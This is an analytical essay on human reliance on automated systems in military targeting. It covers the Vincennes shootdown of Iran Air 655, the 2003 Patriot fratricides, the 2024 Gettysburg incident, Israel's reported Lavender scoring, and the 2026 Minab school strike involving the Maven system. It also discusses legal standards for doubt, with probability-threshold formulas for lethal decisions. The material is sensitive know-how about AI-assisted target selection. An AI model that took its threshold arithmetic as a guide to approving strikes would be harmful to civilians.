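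On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the cruiser destroyed the airliner. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and weapons controls, recorded the aircraft's path and many of the crew's button presses on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compares these tapes with the crew's testimony.

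| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder reply | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, which they linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing, and about 12,400 feet at 12 miles | Descending, with several recalling about 7,800 feet |
| Speed near the end | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Position | Inside the civilian air corridor, 3.4 miles from its centre line | Off the centre line, and appearing to move into an attack position |

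The misidentification began with a reply from a transponder, the device on an aircraft that answers radar signals with a code. Any aircraft can reply in Mode III, but the crew associated Mode II with military aircraft. The sailor responsible for identification saw a Mode II reply on a separate display, which followed a moving aircraft only if he adjusted it by hand. He had left it pointing at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Fogarty thought the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far.

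The sailor announced an F-14. Several others believed that the ship's signals-intelligence team had reported one too, but the team denied this. An operator then tagged the aircraft as an F-14 on the large Aegis screen, so anyone who looked up saw an identification that a person had entered.

The crew's reports on altitude were correct at first. In radio warnings that the ship taped, the crew gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the petty officer who coordinated information about aircraft began to report that it was descending. Fogarty suggested that he may have confused altitude with range, which was falling.

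The large screens could not show altitude as it changed. The captain, Will Rogers, would have had to look at a small readout to see it, but he was concentrating on the gunboats and a jammed gun. His senior air-defence adviser had such a readout directly in front of him but relied on his colleagues. The adviser later testified, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

The airliner's reported speed is harder to explain. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then changed it to 4131 to match another ship's label. A British ship soon used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. A Vincennes operator selected the strike aircraft's track for five seconds when its speed was 448 knots, close to the speed the crew later reported for the airliner. Fogarty found that track numbers were not mixed up on the data link between ships. His finding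 doesn't quite rule out that somebody aboard looked up the old number, but the similar speeds are only suggestive.

### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report on Flight 655 that Aegis had never been able to identify types of aircraft, and that people had to judge this for themselves. The radar operators could not tell how large the aircraft was. Its Mode III reply was consistent with an airliner, but a fighter could also have sent one. The report does not support the common claim that Aegis correctly identified the flight as an airliner and the crew overruled it.

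Aegis correctly measured the aircraft's altitude, speed and course. Fogarty concluded that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied on this information alone. This claim is weaker than the popular version but more useful to designers. The crew needed to see that the aircraft was climbing, so Crowe recommended showing this on the large screens. More trust in the machine might have solved the problem if Aegis had displayed the right label and the crew had ignored it.

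Some people doubted that it was a fighter. One officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. About 18 miles away, two sailors on the frigate USS Sides thought it was an Iranian passenger flight. The captain of the Sides judged it no threat to his ship, partly because of its path and the absence of fighter radar signals. But the aircraft was not flying towards the Sides, so his decision was easier.

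### Automation bias, rejected data or expectation?

The crew's expectations explain the Vincennes case best. Aegis never recommended an attack, and its automatic alert rules did not flag any target during the engagement. The crew was trying to get the system to fire, and one sailor pressed a button in the firing sequence more than 20 times before a colleague completed the required authorisation. The tag on the large screen may have made the F-14 report seem to have a computer's backing, and believing it for that reason would be a form of automation bias. But the system had not generated the tag, and a person made the false reports of a descent.

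The crew acted against correct data from Aegis. For the most part, people either did not look at the numbers or misread them. Nothing in the report suggests that anyone distrusted the system, so this was not algorithm aversion.

The crew had many reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and Iranian fighters had joined an earlier battle in April. Standing orders also told crews to label aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown, assumed enemy". Medical experts advising Fogarty suggested that the petty officer had unconsciously distorted the data to fit a scenario he already believed, which the report calls "scenario fulfillment". The Stark incident is one of 16 influences that Fogarty lists on the captain's decision, and nobody can say how much it contributed.

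Crowe argued that the errors probably did not decide the outcome. Without the F-14 report, he wrote, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and even a climbing aircraft could have attacked within the next nine miles. But much of the other evidence would have looked the same for an airliner. An airliner taking off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai would also fly towards the ship, and it might well not answer a warning. Fogarty thought the pilots of Flight 655 were probably too busy with the climb to monitor the distress frequency. If the crew treated every aircraft from Iran as hostile until proven otherwise, an airliner had no reliable way to show that it was not.

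General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crist's view seems more plausible than Crowe's, because Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited, as the ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter. He turned the firing key only after hearing that the aircraft was diving towards him, when it was about 10 miles away.

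Rogers had little chance to weigh the two errors against each other, because his staff had reported an F-14 as a fact and given him no probability that it was one. Suppose a real attack would have killed 37 people, as on the Stark. If all lives count equally, the probability of an attack would have to exceed 290 / (290 + 37), or 0.89, to justify firing on what might be an airliner with 290 people aboard. If the attack would have killed 300, the threshold would be 0.49. Without a probability, Rogers could not have used either threshold.

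### What happened to the officers

Sharp recommended a court-martial for Brindel, according to officials cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed*. The Navy instead let Brindel and the ship's weapons officer, Basil Moncrief, resign. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, no officer or sailor faced discipline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The defence secretary told Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure, as his memo in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) shows.

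This difference can reasonably be defended. The Stark's officers had left stations empty and let several minutes pass while a known threat approached, whereas Rogers was in a gun battle and acted on what trusted subordinates told him. But Fogarty also found that the adviser's other duties had reduced his ability to assess the aircraft independently, and Crist faulted him for not checking his readout. Someone could have called that negligent without claiming that anyone meant to shoot down an airliner.

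A later captain could easily conclude that holding fire might end his career while a mistaken shot would not. In the formula from earlier sections, a captain who cared only about punishment, and expected it only for false negatives, would set C_FP at zero and fire at any probability above zero. Real captains also want to avoid killing passengers, so the incentive would lower their thresholds, but not to zero. Neither inquiry measured how the outcomes affected later crews.

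### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Unlike on the Vincennes, the system itself misidentified them.

On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery fired, and both airmen died. The Tornado's path happened to fit Patriot's criteria for such missiles. The British board of inquiry, whose report the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found those criteria too broad because they covered missile types used around the world instead of the threat Iraq posed.

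Other safeguards failed too. The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification signal, probably because of a fault on the aircraft. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew lacked a direct data link to its headquarters. The crew had about a minute to decide. The board found that the crew had completed its training, but that the training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

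This case is closer to automation bias than the Vincennes case, since the crew accepted a wrong classification. But given what the crew could check, it is hard to say that they relied on the system too much. A narrower rule would have helped more than a more sceptical crew, and it would have had little downside if it excluded only missiles that Iraq did not have.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. This time the system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander ordered the battery to make its launchers ready, meaning only to prepare for a possible attack and not to approve an engagement. But the battery was in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready removed the last obstacle to firing, and the system launched by itself.

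The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 summary. It found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had worked poorly, that batteries had too little information from other sensors, and that crews had learned to trust a largely automatic system. Patriot was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it engaged nine ballistic missiles, apparently successfully, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

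Errors that are rare per sortie can still make up a large share of engagements. Two wrong engagements in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but Patriot made only 11 engagements in all, so about 18 percent of them were against friendly aircraft. The base rate explains the difference, as it did for the system that examined 100,000 people.

John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot's automation, studied the crews after the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he argues that the designers automated much of the work without thinking enough about what people would still have to do. The Army then trained operators largely through routine drills, which prepared them to follow a procedure but not to recognise when the system had assessed a situation incorrectly. Requiring a person to approve each shot would not fix this, because someone who has only practised approving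 correct classifications has not practised finding wrong ones.

### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, shot down a US F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking ships with drones and missiles, and the cruiser's captain mistook jets returning to their aircraft carrier for anti-ship missiles. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Gettysburg fired at a second jet, which narrowly escaped.

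The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team did not help him correct it. It also described problems with equipment for identifying friendly aircraft, and too little training with the rest of the carrier group. Displays had improved since 1988, but somebody evidently still needed to challenge a mistaken captain.

The investigators judged the decision wrong in light of all the information available to the captain, whereas Fogarty had called Rogers's decision prudent given the information he had and used. Under the more recent standard, a captain can less easily excuse a wrong shot by pointing to a bad report from his staff. This gives captains more reason to check, but it may also give them a reason to hesitate in a real attack.

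### What accident reports leave out

Much of the evidence in these inquiries about why people acted comes from the people themselves. Several of the Vincennes's crew remembered the airliner at about 7,800 feet. Fogarty concluded that one of them was remembering its altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell. The Pentagon's first public account also relied on false information. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe had announced that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The tapes showed that both claims were wrong, but they could not show what Rogers and his air-defence adviser had done at their own consoles, because investigators could not extract that data.

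Investigators also differ in whom they can question. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* considers Sharp's inquiry more authoritative than a House committee's parallel inquiry, because the Navy cross-examined everyone involved while the committee interviewed only enlisted sailors. The four officers whose conduct was at issue had declined, on their lawyers' advice, to make statements to the committee's staff. But the Navy was investigating its own people and equipment, and had an interest in which of them was blamed. Leaked early findings on the Vincennes attributed the error to the operators and not to Aegis, a conclusion that Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* called controversial at the time. The data support much of that conclusion, but they also show that poor displays made the operators' mistakes harder to catch.

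The largest gap in this evidence concerns decisions that never led to an inquiry. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf region in 1988, and nobody knows how many of them crews suspected of being hostile before correctly holding fire. USS Halsey warned away an Iranian F-14 the day before the Vincennes fired, but the inquiry report mentions this only in one sentence of background.

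Suppose that crews override a system's classification 100 times and are right 97 times. The three errors each lead to the loss of a friendly aircraft or ship, and three inquiries describe crews who wrongly overruled the system. Someone who read only those inquiries would conclude that crews should follow the system, although doing so would have turned 97 correct decisions into errors. With Patriot, a reader could just as easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that crews should not follow the system, because its two wrong engagements are much better known than the occasions when crews rightly followed it. To find out how often crews were right, armed forces would have to count every disagreement between crew and system, including the harmless ones in recordings of uneventful days.

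## What do Gaza and Minab show about recommended ground targets?

An officer who approves a planned strike, unlike an air-defence crew, is seldom in danger herself if she leaves a real target alone, and she can usually wait for more evidence with little harm. She therefore has good reason to demand a high degree of certainty. Reports from Gaza and from the Iranian city of Minab describe officers who approved strikes with much less certainty.

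### Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call published Yuval Abraham's investigation *'Lavender'*, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender, which scores people in Gaza on how much they resemble known militants, had flagged as many as 37,000 people early in the war that began in October 2023. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred flagged people by hand and judged that Lavender was right in roughly 90 percent of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining why it had chosen each person. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

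The remaining 10 percent is the share of flagged people whom Lavender had flagged wrongly. If that share held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not militants, though with a sample of 300 the true number could plausibly be between 2,400 and 5,000. An ordinary Gazan's chance of ending up on the list would be much lower than 10 percent, because more than two million people lived in Gaza and 3,700 is less than 0.2 percent of them. The staff sampled only people Lavender had flagged, so the 10 percent figure does not show how many militants it missed.

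People near the bottom of such a list are less likely to be militants than the average person on it. Lavender's real scores are secret, but the invented curves for 100,000 people in the discussion of thresholds give a rough idea of how much less likely. Under those curves, the lowest-ranked person on a list that is 90 percent right has about a 0.76 probability of being a combatant. A force that attacked everyone on that list would be treating a wrong attack as only about three times as bad as a missed militant.

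The 10 percent error rate also depends on who counts as a militant. One officer told Abraham that the size of the list kept changing with the army's definition of a Hamas operative, and that a broader definition brought in police and civil defence workers. Another source said the developers had trained Lavender partly on employees of Gaza's Hamas-run security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally broad definition, they would have marked such people as correctly identified. An error rate from the second week of the war would also not apply to a later list with a lower threshold for inclusion.

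Checking that a target is male removes only the women from the list. A man would pass the check even if Lavender had flagged him because he shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once belonged to a militant. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about three weeks of ten-hour days.

Mistaken identity may not have been the main danger to civilians. The officers said that a program called Where's Daddy? alerted them when a flagged man entered his family home, and that the army often bombed him there. Two of them said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. Under the earlier formula, a strike expected to kill 15 bystanders is justified only if leaving the man alive is at least as bad as those 15 deaths, even when his identity is certain. A 10 percent chance that he is the wrong man adds an average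 of 0.1 wrongful deaths to the 15. The 15 was a limit rather than an average, but a more accurate Lavender would have done little to protect the families of the men it correctly identified.

The Israeli army denied the core of this account in a statement that the Guardian published. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that the "system" is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said analysts must independently verify each target, and it rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

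Later reporting contradicts part of the denial. The Guardian found a video of a February 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence colonel described using machine learning to find unknown members of militant groups. His team ranked people by their similarity to known members and set a threshold. The video confirms that this kind of tool existed but not the 20-second approvals, because he was speaking before the war and said people still made the decisions. In December 2024, the New York Times reported that an order of 7 October 2023 had let officers risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in a strike, which fits what Abraham's sources said about casualties. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its conduct was lawful.

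In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named militants as dead or probably dead as of that May. Gaza's health ministry then put the total killed at about 53,000. The army disputed the figures. If they are right, about 17 percent of the dead were militants Israel could name. That share can't confirm or refute Lavender's reported 10 percent error rate, because most of the others may have been bystanders, and some may have been militants Israel could not name.

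The army and the officers disagree less about Lavender's design than about what happened after it flagged someone. Lavender may formally be only a database that ranks suspects for analysts, and the rules may require an independent check, but that check could still take just 20 seconds in practice. Several sources now support the existence of scoring software and the high casualty limits. The accounts of the sample check and the 20-second reviews still rest on Abraham's interviews, and only the army's records could show how typical they were.

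### How a school stayed on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, at least one American missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, according to a reconstruction by the Associated Press (2026). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a force that reports to Iran's supreme leader.

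The school had once been inside the base. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013 but, by 2016, a fence between the two and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The school also acquired playgrounds and bright paint, according to Just Security, and had its own website. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies much of the US military's information on foreign forces, still classified the building as a military target.

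At least one American analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but the digital tool they used had no link to the official target database, so the people who built target lists never saw the entry. Staff also reviewed the building several times without updating the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years late.

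The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from around 2019, about three years after the fence went up. Newer pictures would have helped, but comparing the old ones with pictures from 2013 would probably have shown a separate site with its own entrance.

The fullest account of the final days before the war comes from a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, which draws on officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. According to The New Indian Express's report on the investigation, diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets within days. US forces struck over 1,000 in the first 24 hours. A list of 1,000 targets that is 99.9 percent correct still contains one wrong target.

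Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all had a part in approving the school as a target, and confidence that it was a military site stayed high through several human reviews. But reviewers who all consult the same record can't check one another. If five reviewers each have an independent 50 percent chance of noticing an error, only one error in 32 gets past all of them. If they all judge by the same database entry, the other four will miss any error the first one misses, and one in two gets through.

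Target vetting is an optional step meant to test the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command did it for Minab. The command's civilian-harm team was by then down to one person and did not review the site. One person could hardly have examined 1,000 targets in a few days.

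The Maven Smart System helped to combine the intelligence and rank the targets. It seems doubtful that Maven, or the language model Claude inside it, also generated the Minab target, though some press accounts say that one or the other generated the day's targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor article, reports that former military leaders think the compound was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades. The New York Times (2026) also writes that Claude does not directly create targets. If these accounts are right, Maven passed on a wrong label that people had entered years before, rather than mistaking a school for a naval building in a picture, so its published accuracy at recognising objects has no bearing on the case.

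### How many people died?

Published death tolls range from about 155 to 182. Minab's prosecutor gave the most detailed one in April, counting 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 of them children and 14 adults. Iranian officials have also said that more than 175 children and teachers died, according to Stewart and Ali's Reuters report, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Military Times attributes the number 168 to UN and Iranian officials, but as a minimum for all the dead, so somebody may have mistaken a total for a count of children. Iran's president was still speaking of 168 murdered children in late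 November, according to Al-Ahed News' *Pezeshkian Vows Iran Will Never Forget Minab School Attack*, although the same article cites Iranian reports of at least 155 dead in all.

The prosecutor's count seems the most credible. It breaks down the dead by category, and an official who wanted to inflate the toll is unlikely to have published a lower figure than state media did. The Associated Press found in July that no final accounting existed.

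### Why did nobody catch the error?

There are four competing explanations for the failure. Palantir's comes from a company statement quoted in Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. CNN's comes from a July report that Cohen summarises and extends in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

| Account | What it claims | Who is behind the claim |
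|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to catch outdated or inconsistent intelligence | Unnamed officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry |
| CNN | Senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence on targets in Iran was badly out of date | Unnamed sources |
| Semafor | The people who compiled and reviewed the target list were to blame, not AI | Former military officials and unnamed people familiar with the campaign |
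| Palantir | It is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and no evidence shows its software was at fault | The company, on the record |

Bloomberg and CNN describe opposite failures. Staff who assumed that Maven would catch stale data trusted it too much, taking the absence of an alert to mean that the record was sound. This kind of omission error usually lets a threat through, but here it helped to kill schoolchildren. Commanders, by contrast, bypassed warnings that were correct.

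Both failures may have occurred. A junior officer might have passed a target along without checking it because she expected Maven to catch any errors, and a general might have dismissed the warning that the record was old. The same person could even have made both mistakes, dismissing a routine message about a record's age because they believed more sophisticated software would detect any real change to the site.

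The New Arab, citing CNN, describes the warnings as alerts built into the platform staff use to develop targets. The alerts prompted users to re-verify old intelligence but did not identify a school. Suppose, for illustration, that 700 of 1,000 records carried such an alert and that 5 of those 700 sites had become civilian. More than 99 percent of the alerts would then have been on sites that had not become civilian, and busy officers would have learned to click past them.

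Ignoring them would still have been a mistake. If each check took an analyst half an hour, 35 analysts could have cleared all 700 in one ten-hour day. CNN's sources say commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war. A commander could reply that the first hours of a war matter most, since an enemy with warning disperses its missiles and staff. That is a good reason to hit a known launcher at once, but a weaker reason to include a building nobody had properly looked at for years, when the force could hit the rest of the base on the first day and come back to that building later.

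If CNN's sources are right, the commanders may have trusted the software and believed the warnings, but decided that the delay wasn't worth it. In that case they effectively lowered the decision threshold for the whole list, without anyone having to say how many wrong targets they would accept.

Semafor's account conflicts with Bloomberg's less than its headline suggests. Albergotti's sources mainly explain how the wrong label arose, while Bloomberg's explain why it survived until the strike. Albergotti's sources are surely right that people created the label and failed to correct it, but people can be to blame for relying on AI too much, so blaming them does not rule out a role for AI. Albergotti also argues, plausibly, that AI would probably not have made this error, because software that compares images or searches the web could have found the school. But Maven was in use and the school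 stayed on the list, and his sources did not know whether anyone had asked for a computer comparison of the images.

Palantir denies responsibility for the data, which nobody has accused it of writing, and for finding flaws in the data, which some staff expected its software to do. It is unclear why they expected this, according to Bloomberg as cited in 72news.ru's *Сбои в работе ИИ привели к удару США по школе в Иране*. If Palantir or the Pentagon had led them to believe it, the denial would look weak. If they had simply assumed it, the fault would lie more with their training. None of the published accounts show which of these happened.

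### What is official?

Almost everything known about the causes comes from people who would not give their names. The Pentagon has confirmed an investigation, but it has neither released the findings nor formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has gone furthest in public. He testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg. In May he called the inquiry "complex" because the school stood on an active Iranian cruise-missile base, a description that is hard to square with the fence and separate entrance in the satellite images. President Trump said in June that he didn't think the missile was American, and conceded in July that a mistake was possible. (A UN fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to hold the United States responsible.)

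Cohen reports that within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources see this as an attempt at damage control. They point out that the White House had been furious a year earlier when a DIA review undercut Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and that the agency's director lost his job.

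A US official gave Cohen a more innocent explanation, saying that the strike needed an independent inquiry, led by a general from outside Central Command, and that this inquiry replaced the third stage. The general submitted his findings in April, and the official said the report had been delayed since then because failures going back years had to be examined. That may explain the late report, but not why Central Command restricted the interviews to a handful of officers, as the sources also claim. Commanders were still striking Iran and could have used what the inquiry had learned about bad target records.

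By October, officials were saying that the investigation had been all but complete for several months. Advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told Pentagon staff that the report would not be published until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force it to hand over the report.

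The report had apparently still not appeared by early December, after the elections. 72news.ru (2026), relaying The Atlantic on 22 November, writes that the Pentagon had not yet named the causes of the strike.

### What Central Command changed

Central Command has changed its procedures without publishing the findings. The Yeshiva World reports that it made dozens of changes to Maven with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also use more open sources, such as public websites, and staff follow stricter procedures for updating information on old targets before a strike.

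These changes address the failure that Bloomberg describes, because Maven now does roughly what some staff had wrongly assumed it already did. A check against public information could well have saved the school, which had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings. But if appearing online as a school were enough to remove a building from the target list, Iran could protect a command post by giving it a false website, and the software's false negatives would rise. So people will still have to investigate the cases the software flags.

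The changes help less with the failure that CNN describes. Commanders who bypassed one set of warnings can bypass another, especially if Maven raises many and most turn out not to matter. Staff may also do less checking themselves now that they have more reason to rely on Maven. Nobody has published figures on how many outdated records the new functions catch, or how many of their alerts are false.

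Maven still can't correct the official target database. If it flags a school and an analyst removes the building from one strike plan, the wrong label stays in the database until somebody corrects it, and the next staff to draw up a target list may find it again. In October the command hosted a symposium on reducing civilian harm, but the reported changes do not include rebuilding the civilian-harm team that Hegseth cut.

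## What does the law of war require before someone acts on a recommendation?

An officer who approves an engagement has the same duties under the law of war whether the recommendation came from software or a sergeant. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out these duties most fully.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Under the rule of distinction in Article 48 of the Protocol, warring parties must distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct operations only against the military ones. Soldiers are lawful targets at almost any time because of their status, with exceptions such as those who have surrendered. Civilians are lawful targets only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use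 makes an effective contribution to military action, and if attacking it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Past military use is not enough to make a building a lawful target, which matters for software that draws on old records. Just Security's *A Targeting Primer on the Iran War* gives the example of a school in Minab that had once been a military facility but was undeniably civilian when the missile struck.

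Lawyers disagree about which members of an armed group count as targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says attackers may target members at any time only if they have a continuous combat function, while the United States says attackers may target any member at any time. A score from a system like Lavender is at most evidence that a man belongs to the group, so somebody still has to decide whether a member such as the group's accountant is a target.

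Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality in Articles 51 and 57 forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". According to a commentary by three participants in the treaty negotiations, this wording excludes remote advantages that might arise at some unknown time. "Excessive" also leaves more room for judgement than the earlier formula, which rules out an attack whenever the harm to bystanders exceeds the harm from sparing the target.

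Article 57 also requires people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and tactics that limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective.

The Protocol binds 174 states, but not the United States, Israel or Iran. According to Just Security, the Protocol's core targeting rules still generally bind those three because the rules reflect customary law, which arises from practices that states follow and accept as obligatory.

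### Doubt favours the civilian

Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must consider that person a civilian. Article 52 similarly requires an attacker in doubt to presume that places such as houses, schools and places of worship are not in military use. There is no opposite presumption that a suspicious object, such as a lorry that might be a rocket launcher, is a military target.

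No general rule requires an attack on a lawful target either. A captain who spares a real launcher may be disobeying an order, or soldiers may die as a result, but she has not broken the rules on targeting. Article 58 comes closest to imposing a duty to act. It requires parties to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from the dangers of military operations. That arguably includes defending a city against missiles, but it does not require striking every launcher.

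The law therefore sets a lower limit on the decision threshold but no upper limit. A force that attacked only at a probability of 0.99 or higher would comply with the rule of doubt, however many of its own soldiers died as a result.

### How much doubt is too much?

If any doubt at all barred an attack, nobody could ever fire. The treaty's negotiators discussed this problem but did not settle how much doubt should bar an attack. They rejected a Belgian and British proposal to presume a person was a civilian until there were reasonable grounds to suppose he was about to commit a hostile act.

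Under the ICRC's guidance, an attacker needs as much certainty as it can reasonably reach in the situation, given the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake would do to its own forces or to civilians. The harm from a mistake resembles C_FP and C_FN in the earlier formulas, and the urgency resembles W, the loss from waiting.

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, turn a similar idea into a formula. They compare the value of the effect that the attackers want, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, with the harm from hitting a civilian by mistake, multiplied by the probability of that. The probability of achieving the effect has three parts: that the identification is right, that the weapon works, and that destroying the target brings about the effect. If the weapon is equally likely to kill the person whoever he is, that part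 cancels out. Write V for the value of the effect, N for how far the target's death would bring it about, and H for the harm of killing a civilian by mistake. The attack is then lawful, on their approach, if

p × N × V > (1 − p) × H

which gives

p > H / (H + N × V)

This is the earlier threshold, with H as C_FP and N × V as C_FN. If H is 1 and the death of an insurgent commander would certainly bring about an effect worth 9 (N = 1, V = 9), the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. If his group would quickly replace him, so that N is a third, the threshold rises to 0.25. For a junior fighter with an N × V of 0.25, it is 0.8.

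The first result is alarming, because nine in ten people attacked at that probability would be civilians. Schmitt and Schauss would probably reject it, since they say nobody should apply the formula mechanically and accept that speculation can't justify an attack. Schmitt has also argued for a stricter minimum. In *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Articles of War, 2023), he recalls that he and two colleagues urged the Pentagon to recognise a presumption of civilian status at least where most of the evidence points to it or the officer isn't "fairly confident". This suggests a minimum above 0.5, which the formula alone does not provide.

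Adil Haque, a law professor, builds in such a minimum. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise his view, the evidence that someone is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that he isn't, and must be reliable enough to support a belief at all. Above that minimum, he demands more certainty as the danger from sparing the person falls. Suppose a soldier sees three armed men. If they pose no immediate threat, Haque would require the highest level of certainty that they are insurgents. He would accept somewhat less if they seem about to attack a similar number of people, and only the minimum if they seem about to attack many more. (He does not discount soldiers' lives here, since the potential victims can be soldiers or civilians.)

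A single probability doesn't capture Haque's condition about reliability. A base rate might give a boat a 0.95 chance of being hostile before anyone has looked at it. That probability passes any threshold below 0.95, but Haque could still object that the attacker has almost no evidence about this particular boat.

Another law professor, Geoffrey Corn, proposes tiers of proof borrowed from American search-and-seizure law. Reasonable suspicion would be enough for obvious military equipment, but for civilians suspected of taking part in hostilities he would require a preponderance of the evidence. That usually means a probability above 0.5, the threshold someone would choose if they thought wrongly attacking and wrongly holding fire were equally bad.

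The US Law of War Manual moved towards the majority view in 2023. Its 2015 edition had denied that customary law contains any presumption of civilian status. The revised text requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Commanders may attack despite some doubt if they decide in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target.

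| View | Test | As a probability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | The certainty reasonably achievable in the circumstances | Varies, and is higher when there is time to check |
| Haque | Evidence that clearly favours attack and is reliable enough for belief | Clearly above 0.5, and higher when sparing the target is less dangerous |
| Schmitt and Schauss | Expected value of the attack exceeds expected harm from misidentification | H / (H + N × V), with only speculation ruled out in advance |
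| US Manual since 2023 | Available information, assessed in good faith, indicates a military objective | No figure, and some doubt is acceptable |

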